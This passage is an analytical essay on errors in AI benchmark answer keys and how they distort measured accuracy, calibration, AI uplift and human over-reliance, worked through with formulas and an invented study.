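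Specialists checked CMT-Benchmark more fully, reviewing all 50 questions regardless of what the model had answered. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and excluded one. On CritPt, they reviewed 56 challenges, found 21 faulty, repaired 19 and excluded two. The reviewers didn't have CritPt's official answers, so they had to derive their own. That took more work, but it meant a mistaken official answer couldn't mislead them.

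The choice between repairing and excluding faulty questions greatly affects the results. After excluding the 86 faulty HLE physics questions, the team retested GPT-5.6-Sol on the remaining 116, and its average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The percentage rose because the total shrank from 202 questions to 116, while the number marked correct went from about 96 to about 91.

Removing faulty questions from the total can be right, since they shouldn't count against anyone. But the audit removed them only from among the questions the model had failed. If the model had matched a faulty key, the question stayed in and the model kept the credit. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different questions, and they point out that the model often solved excluded problems correctly. Their CMT-Benchmark result avoids most of this difficulty because 49 of the 50 questions stayed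 in use. The score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, although the repairs had changed some of the wording.

Mathematics answer keys can also contain many errors, even though a proof leaves less room for argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) that its update had addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics questions. Hard problems give their writers many chances to make mistakes, and few people can spot them.

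### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Questions examined | What the figure counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureHouse | HLE chemistry and biology, text only | answers in conflict with published evidence | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | HLE biology, chemistry and health | disputes left after several reviews and authors' replies | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | the same subset | questions with at least one dissenting expert | 25% |
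| Phan and colleagues | sample of 300 from all of HLE | disputes left after authors' replies | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | all of HLE | questions repaired in any part | 46% |
| Ansari and colleagues | HLE physics, only where the model failed | faulty questions, as a share of all 202 | at least 43% |
| Ansari and colleagues | all of CMT-Benchmark | faulty questions | 60% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 56 CritPt challenges | faulty questions | 38% |
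| Epoch AI | FrontierMath | problems with errors that the update addressed | 42% |

These rates come from different subjects, so they would differ even if every audit had followed the same procedure. But the rate also depends on what is counted, as the audit by Zhai and colleagues shows. The team changed the problem or answer in about 26% of the text-only questions and repaired 46% of all the questions in some way. Only 27% of all the questions passed the first stage unaltered and entered the verified set. The share of questions that "had problems" could therefore be reported as 26%, 46% or 73%.

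The share depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Zhai's reviewers verified a question only if they were satisfied that it was sound, so any doubt counted against it. In the developers' audit, a question's author could answer objections, which protects the key more. This stops a careless reviewer from condemning a good question, but it also lets a persuasive author talk a reviewer out of a correct objection, much as a validator may give in after reading the official explanation.

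The number of objections required to flag a question also matters, because a team that requires only one will flag many sound questions. Suppose three experts review a sound question and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. At least one will object 14% of the time, but two or more will object only 0.7% of the time.

Requiring a majority has the opposite weakness. Phan and colleagues mention cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. A lone reviewer could equally know of a paper that refutes an answer, and a majority vote would discard that knowledge. It makes more sense to look closer after a single objection and then decide based on the reasons given. The team can report both numbers, as the exam's developers did.

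Most of these audits, like Rein's estimate for GPQA, also count badly worded questions whose keyed answer is right. In the invented study, an audit that counted such questions would report a figure above 10%, and that figure would be correct by the audit's own definition.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam was likely to have a high error rate because of how its developers selected the questions. They wanted questions that AI models couldn't answer, so contributors had to test each one on several models before submitting it. If the answer was a short text or number, every model had to fail. On multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report more than 70,000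 attempts, of which about 13,000 reached human review.

Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly removes sound questions much faster than ones with wrong keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the model solves 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 questions and leaves 190. It also keeps the 50 with wrong keys, because a model that finds the right answer to one of them doesn't match the key. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240).

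If e is the key error rate before filtering and a is the share of sound questions the model solves, then:

share of wrong keys after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

This assumes that the model never matches a wrong key. If it errs on 20% of those questions as well, and a third of its errors coincide with the key, about three of the 50 drop out and the share falls from 21% to 20%. The model's ability has a much larger effect:

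| Model solves this share of sound questions | Wrong keys after filtering, starting from 5% |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

As models improve, a set filtered for the questions they fail contains a larger share of questions with errors in the answer key. If a model can solve 95% of the sound questions, more than half of its apparent failures come from errors in the key. Teams that use the latest models to find "hard" questions face this problem unless they write much harder questions than before.

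In the exam's case, fewer than one attempt in five survived the filter. If each attempt had been a separate question, a wrong-key rate of a little over 3% among all submissions would have been enough to produce 18% among the survivors. The real process was more complicated, because contributors could rework a question and try again, and later reviews removed some of the errors. Still, the calculation shows that the final set could have had this many wrong keys even if the contributors were careful.

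The filter also gave contributors misleading feedback. A contributor who made an algebra mistake would see several leading AI models "fail" the question, which looked the same as having written a very hard problem. The developers offered $500,000 in prizes, up to $5,000 per question, so contributors had little reason to doubt an apparent success.

A hidden-truth study can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Its designers need some wrong AI answers to see whether participants catch them, and the obvious way to find these is to run the AI on a set of questions and keep those where it disagrees with the key. Designers can fix this by validating the key before running the AI. If experts first reduce the key's error rate from 5% to 1%, the same filter with the same 80%-accurate model leaves wrong keys on about 5% of the questions kept. Checking each selected AI error by hand also works,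 and takes less work when the study needs only a few dozen errors.

### Checking only the answers marked wrong

Auditing only the questions on which the AI was marked wrong saves expert time, but it can only raise the AI's score. If the auditors find a wrong key, the AI may gain a mark, but it can't lose one because nobody checks the questions it was marked right on. Ansari's team audited four of its six sets this way, with the stated aim of reducing the burden on reviewers.

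Suppose the AI in the invented study actually gets 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong. The key gives the same wrong answer on 30 of those. The key's other 70 errors are on questions the AI answered correctly.

| AI's answer | Keyed answer | Questions | AI's mark before the audit | AI's mark after the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 880 | right | right |
| right | wrong | 70 | wrong | right |
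| wrong | right | 20 | wrong | wrong |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | 30 | right | right |

Before the audit, the AI scores 91%. The auditors review the 90 answers marked wrong, correct 70 keys and confirm 20 real errors, which raises the score to 98%. The AI's true accuracy is 95%, so the original key understated it by 4 percentage points and the corrected key overstates it by 3. The audit found only 70 of the 100 wrong keys and could not reveal the other 30, because it covered only answers marked wrong.

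Those 30 shared errors are far more than chance would produce. If the AI's errors were independent of the key's, the AI would get about 5 of the 100 wrongly keyed questions wrong and would give the key's wrong answer on only one or two. The audited score would then be about 95.2%, and the bias would hardly matter. A one-sided audit is dangerous when the AI and the key share a source of error, such as the same textbook.

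Medical researchers have argued over the same design under the name "discrepant analysis". To evaluate a new test for an infection, laboratories compared it with an established one, then used a third test only on the samples where the first two disagreed. In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Alula Hadgu (1996) criticised the practice because it biases the results in favour of the new test. Retesting can turn a disagreement into a success for the new test, but samples on which both tests made the same mistake are never retested. The bias grows if the third test works much like the new one, because the two may then make the same errors. The same concern applies to using one AI model to help judge whether another was right.

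An audit that checks only the questions a model fails can miss many of the faulty ones. In CMT-Benchmark, before any repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol had at least one of its four attempts accepted on 36 of the 50 questions (72%). A reviewer who looked only at the 14 it failed every time would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions found by the full review. Some of the missed questions may have had the right keyed answer and only poor wording, but the model's success was still a poor guide to whether a question was sound.

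The remedy is to also audit a random sample of the answers marked right. In the invented study, 910 answers are initially marked right, and 30 of them match a wrong key. A random sample of 150 would contain about five of those 30. If the auditors recognised all five, the team could estimate that between about 13 and 69 wrong keys remained among the 910, which is a wide range but much better than assuming there are none.

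### Finding the questions worth a second look

A team with no budget for a full audit can start with the questions on which the best performers score worst. On a sound question, people or models who do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than those who do badly, and a wrong key reverses this. Suppose strong test-takers choose the right answer to a four-option question 90% of the time and weak ones 50%. If the key is wrong and errors are spread evenly over the other three options, the strong group will match the key only about 3% of the time and the weak group about 17%.

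*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea to the answers of many AI models. Its method assumes that a single overall score describes a model's ability reasonably well, calculates the range in which each question's statistics should then fall, and flags the questions outside it. Experts reviewed the flagged questions in nine benchmarks, and in the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of them really had a problem. At that rate, 50 flagged questions would include 42 faulty ones, whereas 50 drawn at random from the invented study would include about five with wrong keys.

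But 84% was the best result, and precision doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. The method will also flag some good questions, such as a chemistry question in a test mostly about physics, because the strongest physicists may have no advantage on it. And if the strongest models have all learned the key's mistake, the faulty question will look excellent.

The invented study has only one participant's decision on each question, so the team can't compute these statistics from the participants' answers. The team would need to run several AI models on the questions instead. Models of very different ability are more useful than several of the best ones, because the method depends on the contrast between strong and weak models.

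The models' own confidence gives a weaker signal. Zhai and colleagues found that after experts repaired a badly worded problem, models' reported confidence rose by an average of 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. That difference is too small to identify individual questions. But when a strong model very confidently contradicts the key, the question belongs near the top of the list. On the questions Zhai's team changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. Much of its apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the old key had marked wrong.

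*DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims in AI-written research reports, uses a standing procedure called audit-then-score to handle such disagreements. The answer key begins as a set of provisional labels with reasons attached. When an AI checker's verdict differs from a label, the checker has to submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether that evidence is good enough. If it is, the key is changed before scoring.

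The project also tested the experts by mixing in a hidden set of claims whose correct labels the team had already verified. Working without assistance, the experts labeled only 60.8% of these claims correctly. After four rounds of audit-then-score, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Even experts seem to find it much easier to judge two well-argued positions than to label a claim from scratch.

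Audit-then-score examines only disputed labels, so it can miss an error that the key and the AI checker share. The hidden claims partly guard against this, because they measure the auditors' accuracy whether or not anybody objects. A team with an ordinary multiple-choice key can do something similar by planting questions with known wrong keys in its audit. If the auditors catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing at least a fifth of the real ones too. Wrong keys that experts found in an earlier round are better than invented ones, because at least one expert has already accepted them as correct.

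## How wrong keys lower and distort measured accuracy

Even after a careful audit, some wrong answers will remain in the key, and they affect everyone's score. The size of the effect depends on how often the key is wrong, how often the person or AI answering is right, and how often their wrong answers match the key's.

Call anyone who answers the questions a respondent, whether that is a participant, an expert or an AI model. A respondent's true accuracy, a, is the share of questions they really answer correctly. Researchers never see a. They see measured accuracy, the share of answers that match the key, and there are two ways to match:

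- The respondent and the key are both right. This has probability a(1 − e), where e is the key error rate.
- Both are wrong and have the same wrong answer. This has probability (1 − a)eq, where q is the matching rate.

So:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)eq

The first term is credit for right answers, and the second is credit for wrong answers that match a wrong key. A right answer to a wrongly keyed question appears in neither term because it is marked wrong. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the respondent is equally likely to be right whether or not the key is wrong, which may not be true.

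In the invented study, the key is wrong on a tenth of the questions (e = 0.1), and a wrong answer to one of those questions has a one-in-three chance of matching the key (q = 1/3). Suppose someone answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly. The key is right on 720 of those, so the other 80 correct answers are marked wrong. Of the 200 wrong answers, 20 are on wrongly keyed questions, and about 7 of those match the key and are marked correct. The measured score is about 727, or 72.7%, when the true accuracy is 80%.

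| True accuracy | Both right | Same wrong answer | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 900 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 95% | 855 | 2 | 85.7% |
| 80% | 720 | 7 | 72.7% |
| 60% | 540 | 13 | 55.3% |
| 25% | 225 | 25 | 25.0% |

Someone who guesses at random loses nothing, because a guess is as likely to match a wrong keyed answer as a right one. The loss grows with ability and reaches 10 points for someone who is always right. It also grows with e. If the key were wrong on 40% of the questions, a respondent with 95% true accuracy would score about 58%. Losses that large may be realistic. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit by Ansari and colleagues, though the second score is from a smaller set of questions.

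### Where the ceiling is

A perfect respondent scores 1 − e, or 90% in the invented study. Researchers don't know e, so some have estimated this ceiling from the rate at which experts agree. Rein recommends this for GPQA in a blog post hosted by NYU. He uses the 74% agreement on the unfiltered questions, and suggests not reading much into differences between models above that score. He argues that a set with many mistakes can still be useful, because a rising score below the ceiling means that models know more science. Above the ceiling, some of the extra marks must come from questions on which the experts disagreed, which are likely to contain mistakes.

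Language researchers have long made a similar claim, that no AI system can beat the agreement between annotators, the people who label text for training and testing these systems. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this claim. They quote six papers that state it, none of which cites a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. They also found 20 systems, described in six papers, that had beaten the supposed limit. The median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

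Those 20 systems show that this can happen but not how often, because Boguslav and Cohen picked papers in which it had happened. The comparison can also be unfair to the annotators. Researchers usually report a system's performance as F1, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of true positives it finds. For annotators they often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two are comparable only if chance agreement is close to zero, which Boguslav and Cohen say is common in tasks such as marking names in a text.

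Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations in which they could score annotators and a model on the same measure. Two simulated annotators gave yes-or-no labels with some randomness, so either could mislabel a borderline case. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels, then the model and both annotators labelled 100 new examples. The annotators had an average F1 of 0.58 when measured against each other, while the model had 0.67 when measured against the annotators.

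The model does better because it always picks the likelier label, while the annotators sometimes don't. Suppose each annotator gives the likelier label 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always gives the likelier label agrees with each of them 80% of the time. Richie and colleagues then tested 54 combinations of conditions, and the model did better in 46. In the other eight, it lacked information that the annotators were using, and in seven of those its choices, like theirs, were partly random.

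The same reasoning resolves most of the dispute about GPQA. Agreement between a writer and a validator falls whenever either makes a mistake, but only the writer's mistakes lower a perfect respondent's score. If the two are equally accurate and agree on 74% of the questions, the key is right on 86%, so a perfect respondent scores 86%. The 12-point difference comes from questions that the writer got right and the validator got wrong. A model can climb from 74% to 86% by answering those questions correctly, without predicting anybody's mistakes, and such a model is better at science than the validators.

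Agreement equals the ceiling only when the validators never make mistakes. If experts' mistakes are independent and the key is better than guessing, the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate, so Rein's rule is cautious, though it may lead researchers to dismiss real improvements. Shared mistakes can push agreement above the ceiling. If every expert had learned the same errors, they would agree on 100% of the questions while the ceiling stayed at 90%.

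*TamilEOT* (2026) is a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. The two sources of evidence it records for each label agree on only 62.3% of the test clips, but spot checks put the labels' accuracy at 97.1%, an unusually wide gap. The project treats 97.1% as the ceiling on measured accuracy, but cautions that the estimate comes from one listener and 197 clips.

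The share of faulty questions can't be used in place of e either. OpenAI had software engineers review SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that a model passes if its code passes certain tests. They judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken. If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 66%, but the best pass rate is 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least 105 of the broken tasks. A model can also be marked correct on a badly worded question if the keyed answer is correct.

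### How a score can pass the ceiling

Under the formula, nobody can score above 1 − e unless the key is wrong more often than it is right. A respondent who does must be going wrong on the same questions as the key, and in the same way, more often than chance would allow. A more general version of the formula covers this case:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × (accuracy where the key is right) + e × (share of wrong keys matched)

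Suppose an AI in the invented study correctly answers all 900 questions whose keys are right and matches the wrong key on 60 of the other 100. It scores 96%, although its true accuracy is at most 94%. A second AI that answered every question correctly would score 90% and appear less accurate than the first.

A model can raise its score by reproducing wrong labels, as has happened with RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents that models sort by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of the labels are wrong, yet a model can score 98.8%. Even if all of that model's misses were on wrong labels, it would still have matched nearly nine in ten of them. One likely reason is that about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages. A model can repeat the label it learned for the near-duplicate, which may well be the same wrong label.

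A model can match a wrong key because it has seen the key, or something very close to it, or because it has learned the same misconception as the writer. It may also have become good at guessing what a question writer would say, for instance when the mistake is an obvious typing error. Rein thinks this last ability is worth measuring in its own right, since understanding other people's mistakes is useful in many fields. But you can't tell from a rising score which of the three caused it.

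Rein assumes that models learn to answer questions with correct keys before they learn to match the wrong keys. That may be true when a key is wrong because of a typing error, but a popular misconception is probably easier to learn than its correction. A weak model could therefore get credit for wrong answers long before its score reaches the ceiling.

### What 96% on GPQA Diamond shows

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond means it differs from the keys on about 7 of the 198 questions. If it never matches a wrong key, at most 7 keys can be wrong. If it matches a third of the wrong keys, up to 11 could be wrong, rising to 15 if it matches half and 29 if it matches three quarters. The score therefore sets a maximum number of wrong keys only if we assume how often the model matches them. It sets no minimum, because the keys could all be correct and all 7 differences could be the model's errors.

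The score is also a poor guide to which leading model is best. Artificial Analysis has Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, one percentage point behind, which is a difference of only two questions. If the key is wrong on two or three questions, the order could easily be reversed. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test "clearly saturated". Rein considers Diamond a valid measure of ability well past 74%, because its keys have survived validation, but he warns that gains will at some point come mostly from predicting writers' mistakes. He doesn't say where that point is, and at 96% it would be hard to rule out that models have reached it.

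Checking where models' answers fit the key poorly can still suggest which Diamond questions to recheck. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed this way. Typically, the weaker models answered these almost at random, while the stronger ones converged on an option that the key marks wrong. A wrong key would produce exactly this pattern. The paper assumes that the keys are right, since non-experts can't judge these questions, and instead suggests that a tempting wrong option drew the stronger models to it. *FindTheFlaws*, which prepared its own version of Diamond, also noted several questions on which one of the original validators had doubted the answer. Experts could check both sets of questions in a few days.

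### Gains look smaller

Researchers often care less about the score itself than about how much AI help raises it. Subtracting one measured accuracy from another gives:

measured gain = true gain × (1 − e(1 + q))

The multiplier in the invented study is 0.867. If AI help raises true accuracy from 60% to 80%, measured accuracy rises from 55.3% to 72.7%, so a 20-point gain is measured as about 17 points. A team with good estimates of e and q can correct for this by solving the formula for true accuracy.

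Even a loss of under 3 points makes the gain harder to detect, because the difference between the groups is smaller and scores nearer 50% vary more by chance. A study that compares two separate groups would need almost 50% more participants to detect this gain as reliably as with a perfect key.

The shrinkage depends on the key's mistakes being unrelated to the AI's. In the earlier example of a one-sided audit, an AI with 95% true accuracy shared 30 of the key's wrong answers and scored 91%. If participants are right 60% of the time on their own and then copy every answer from that AI, their true gain is 35 percentage points, but the study would measure almost 36 because the shared mistakes offset all the shrinkage that the wrong keys would otherwise cause. The key therefore understates an AI's benefit when the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', and can overstate it when the AI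 makes the same mistakes as they do.

### Rightly confident people look overconfident

Many studies ask participants how sure they are of their answers. A well-calibrated person who is 95% sure of each answer is right on 95% of them. In the invented study, that person scores about 86% because some of the keys are wrong, and a researcher who compares confidence with score will wrongly conclude that the person is overconfident by 9 points.

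Wrong keys lower measured accuracy more at high confidence than at low. People who are 60% confident and right 60% of the time score about 55%, which is 5 points too low, while people who are certain and always right score 90%, which is 10 points too low. On a graph of accuracy against confidence, the line would start near the diagonal and fall further below it as confidence rises, which is also how real overconfidence often looks. Someone who is underconfident, and says 86% when they are right 95% of the time, will appear perfectly calibrated.

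Wrong keys can lead to a false conclusion about AI. Suppose participants are well calibrated both with and without AI help, and the help raises their accuracy and confidence from 60% to 80%. Wrong keys could make them appear overconfident by about 5 percentage points without help and about 7 with it. A researcher could then wrongly report that AI makes people overconfident.

### When the key fails on the hard questions

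Wrong keys are probably more common on hard questions than on easy ones, although most of the arithmetic so far has assumed that they are spread evenly. Writers make more mistakes on hard questions, and selecting questions that models fail concentrates the wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that this kind of selection has the same effect on image collections. Among the five most accurate models it studied, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images that its checks had flagged as mislabelled. That figure alone doesn't prove that wrong labels cluster on hard images, since most of a very accurate model's apparent errors will be on wrong labels wherever they are. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet, a widely used photo collection, have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as the original.

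A respondent loses marks by answering correctly where the key is wrong. If wrong keys do cluster on hard questions, people who can answer those questions with an AI's help will lose many more marks than people who can't answer them.

Suppose that participants in the invented study are right on only 30% of the 100 wrongly keyed questions without help and 70% with it, while their true accuracy over all 1,000 questions still rises from 60% to 80%. Their measured accuracy is then 59.3% without help and 74.0% with it, a gain of under 15 points, compared with 17 when the wrong keys were spread evenly. If the AI made no difference on the wrongly keyed questions, the measured gain would be the full 20 points.

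If the wrongly keyed answer is tempting, more than a third of the participants who get the question wrong may pick it. In the extreme case, all of them do. Unaided participants would then score 64%, which is higher than their true accuracy, and aided participants would score 76%. The measured gain from AI help would be 12 points, when the true gain is 20.

Reporting easy and hard questions separately doesn't solve the problem, and it may make AI seem to help less on hard questions even when it doesn't. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong keys are among the 200 hardest questions, so that the key is wrong on 30% of those and on 5% of the rest. Suppose also that AI help truly adds 20 percentage points to accuracy on both kinds of question, and that wrong answers match a wrong key the usual one third of the time. The study would then measure a gain of nearly 19 points on the easier questions and 12 on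 the hardest, and the whole difference would come from the wrong keys.

### Do novices with AI really beat experts?

Claims that AI users or AI models outperform experts usually compare how often each matches a key that other experts wrote. Some of these comparisons are flawed even when the key is correct. For example, Artificial Analysis describes GPQA Diamond as questions on which PhD experts reach 65%, but that figure comes from the unfiltered set. Experts must have scored higher on Diamond because of how its questions were chosen.

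*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) has a better comparison, with expert scores for four sets of biology questions. Novices with access to AI models outscored the experts on three sets, including one by 41.3% to 31.0% and another by 27.7% to 22.2%. The experts scored higher on the fourth, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

In these three sets, respondents must pick out every correct statement from a list. There are so many possible combinations that two wrong answers will seldom coincide by chance, so q is close to zero. But a mistake about one statement makes the whole keyed answer wrong. The expert version had 4 to 10 statements per question. If 2% of statements were keyed wrongly, the key would be wrong on 8% of the questions with four statements and 18% of those with ten.

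When q is close to zero, wrong keys lower both groups' scores in the same proportion. If 10% of the keyed answers were wrong, the measured accuracies of 41.3% and 31.0% would correspond to true accuracies of about 46% and 34%. The novices would still be ahead, by slightly more than the study reports, so key errors unrelated to the participants' answers can't have created their lead.

Mistakes that the key shares with the AI models could have inflated the novices' lead over the experts, because novices would get credit for wrong answers and experts who knew better would lose marks. But with 10% of the key wrong, erasing the 10-point lead would require the experts to be right on every wrongly keyed question and the novices to be right on none and match a few of the wrong keys. It is hard to believe that experts who matched the key only 31% of the time did that well. The 5.5-point lead is less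 secure. With 20% of the key wrong, it would disappear if the experts were right on just over a quarter of the wrongly keyed questions, the novices were right on none, and neither group matched the wrong answers.

Wrong keys therefore seem unlikely to explain the larger lead. The low scores are more suspect, since 31% could reflect a very hard test or a poor key. The working conditions are a more obvious concern. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI models or ask colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample, so some of the lead may come from the extra time.

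They also found that both groups of novices were overconfident. Among answers given with 100% confidence, average accuracy was about 45% for novices with AI and 35% for those without. For all of those answers to be right, the key would have to be wrong on more than half of the questions, so much of the overconfidence is probably real. Randomly placed key errors would not explain the 10-point difference between the groups either, because they would lower both scores equally if the groups were equally accurate.

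## How following a correct AI comes to be scored as over-reliance

In the invented study, wrong keys lower a respondent's measured accuracy by at most ten percentage points. They can distort measures of reliance far more, because those measures depend on how people behave on particular groups of questions. Over-reliance is measured only on the questions the AI got wrong. A good AI gives few wrong answers, so that group is small, and a faulty key can fill it with questions the AI answered correctly.

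### Sorting the AI's apparent errors

Suppose the team could run the invented study with either of two AIs. The weaker one is wrong on 30% of the questions and the stronger one on 5%. Each AI's errors are independent of the key's, so when an AI and the key are both wrong on a question, they give the same answer a third of the time.

| AI's answer | Keyed answer | Team marks the AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
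| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | right | 630 | 855 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 70 | 95 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 270 | 45 |
| wrong | wrong, on a different option | wrong | 20 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong, on the same option | right | 10 | 2 |

The team would mark 360 of the weaker AI's answers wrong, and 70 of those (19%) would actually be correct. It would mark only 143 of the stronger AI's answers wrong, but 95 of those (66%) would actually be correct.

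The stronger AI makes fewer real mistakes. It also answers more of the wrongly keyed questions correctly, and the team marks those answers wrong. If b is the AI error rate, e the key error rate and q the matching rate, then:

share of apparent AI errors that are correct = (1 − b)e / ((1 − b)e + b(1 − eq))

The numerator is the number of wrongly keyed questions that the AI answered correctly. The denominator is that number plus the number of the AI's real errors, excluding errors that match a wrong key, because the team marks those as correct.

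| AI error rate | Correct share of apparent errors, if 10% of keys are wrong | If 2% of keys are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 30% | 19% | 4% |
| 10% | 48% | 15% |
| 5% | 66% | 28% |
| 2% | 84% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 67% |

As an AI becomes more accurate, a larger share of its apparent errors are actually mistakes in the answer key. When the AI and the key are wrong about equally often, roughly half of the apparent errors are correct answers. A key that is wrong on 2% of the questions is good enough for studying an AI that is wrong on 30% of them. If the AI is wrong on only 1%, two thirds of the errors found with the same key would be correct answers.

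The team can't see any of this in its own data, where the stronger AI seems to be wrong 14% of the time, a believable error rate. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, reviewers blamed the question or key for 86 of 98 rejected answers, which suggests that real studies with strong models could have the same problem.

When the stronger AI disagrees with the key, the key is wrong 69% of the time (98 of 143 questions, including three on which both are wrong). For the weaker AI, the figure is 25%. Even with the stronger AI, a disagreement only justifies checking the question, because changing the key to the AI's answer every time would introduce a new error in about a third of cases.

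### The same behaviour with a different score

Suppose participants in the invented study accept 90% of the AI's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, whichever AI they use. True over-reliance is then 40% and true under-reliance is 10%.

With the weaker AI, participants accept 63 of the 70 correct answers that the team marks wrong, and 116 of the 290 answers that really are wrong. That is 179 of the 360 answers marked wrong, so measured over-reliance is 50%. With the stronger AI, they accept about 86 of the 95 correct answers marked wrong and 19 of the 48 that really are wrong, so measured over-reliance is 73%.

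A team that ran the study with the weaker AI a few years ago and repeated it with the stronger one today would see measured over-reliance rise from 50% to 73%. It might report that people have grown complacent as AI has improved, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

Errors in the answer key make people look too trusting but hardly change measured under-reliance. The team marks 857 of the stronger AI's answers right, and only about two of those are actually wrong, so measured under-reliance stays at 10%. It is 11% with the weaker AI.

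Researchers also want to know whether people can tell good advice from bad, which the overall rate of following the AI doesn't show. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same level of reliance can go with quite different accuracies, depending on which recommendations people override. The natural measure of this ability is the gap between how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. In the invented study the true gap is 50 points, but the team would measure 39 with the weaker AI and 17 with the stronger.

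A gap of 17 points could hide an improvement in human oversight, even though it looks like a failure. Suppose that after training, participants accept 95% of correct answers and only 30% of wrong ones. Their true over-reliance has fallen by a quarter. But with the stronger AI, they now accept 90 of the 95 correct answers that the team marks wrong, and 14 or 15 of the 48 answers that really are wrong. The total is again 105 out of 143, so measured over-reliance stays at 73% and the team concludes that training did not reduce it.

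The distortion is largest for participants who are good at judging the AI. Someone who accepts 60% of its answers, whether or not they are right, has a measured over-reliance of 60% under any key. For the same reason, the distortion shrinks if people find the AI's correct answers less convincing on the wrongly keyed questions, perhaps because they share the key writer's misconception. If they accepted only 60% of the correct answers on those questions, measured over-reliance with the stronger AI would be 53%.

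The same problem affects tests of whether a feature of the AI helps people tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) split its results by whether the AI was correct. Participants overrode 40.0% of the incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The effect of explanations on following the AI didn't differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell the two apart. If much of the "incorrect" advice in such a study were really correct, a true difference in that effect would be harder to detect. With the invented study's key and stronger AI, the difference would shrink to a third, and detecting it would take roughly nine times as many decisions.

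Some teams avoid most of this by writing the wrong advice themselves. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, generated both correct and incorrect advice for each question and showed participants one or the other at random. If the team in the invented study picked its wrong advice at random from the non-keyed options, that advice would be right about 3% of the time overall, because a third of the picks would hit the right answer when the key was wrong. Measured over-reliance would be 42%, close to the true 40%. But the team's "correct" advice would now repeat every error in the key, and participants who rejected those errors would count as under-relying, so measured under-reliance would rise from 10% to 15%.

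### Measures that start from the first answer

Many newer studies restrict their measures to people whose first answer differed from the AI's. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

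relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer) / (all cases with a wrong first answer and a right AI answer)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite the AI's wrong answer) / (all cases with a right first answer and a wrong AI answer)

Both would be 100% for someone with perfect judgement. To see how a wrong key affects these percentages, suppose participants answer 40% of the questions correctly before they see the AI's answer, and their mistakes are spread randomly across the other three options.

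The acceptance rates then imply the true values. When the AI is right, 40% of participants already agree with it. For acceptance to reach 90%, five in six of the others must switch, so relative AI reliance is 83%. When the AI is wrong, 20% of participants have already chosen the same wrong option. For acceptance to reach 40%, a quarter of the others must switch. If the rest keep their first answer, relative self-reliance is 75%.

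A wrong key has little effect on relative AI reliance, because that measure uses only the AI answers that the team marks right. Relative self-reliance uses the AI answers marked wrong, but only when the participant's first answer is marked right. On a wrongly keyed question, that happens only if the participant starts with the same wrong answer as the key.

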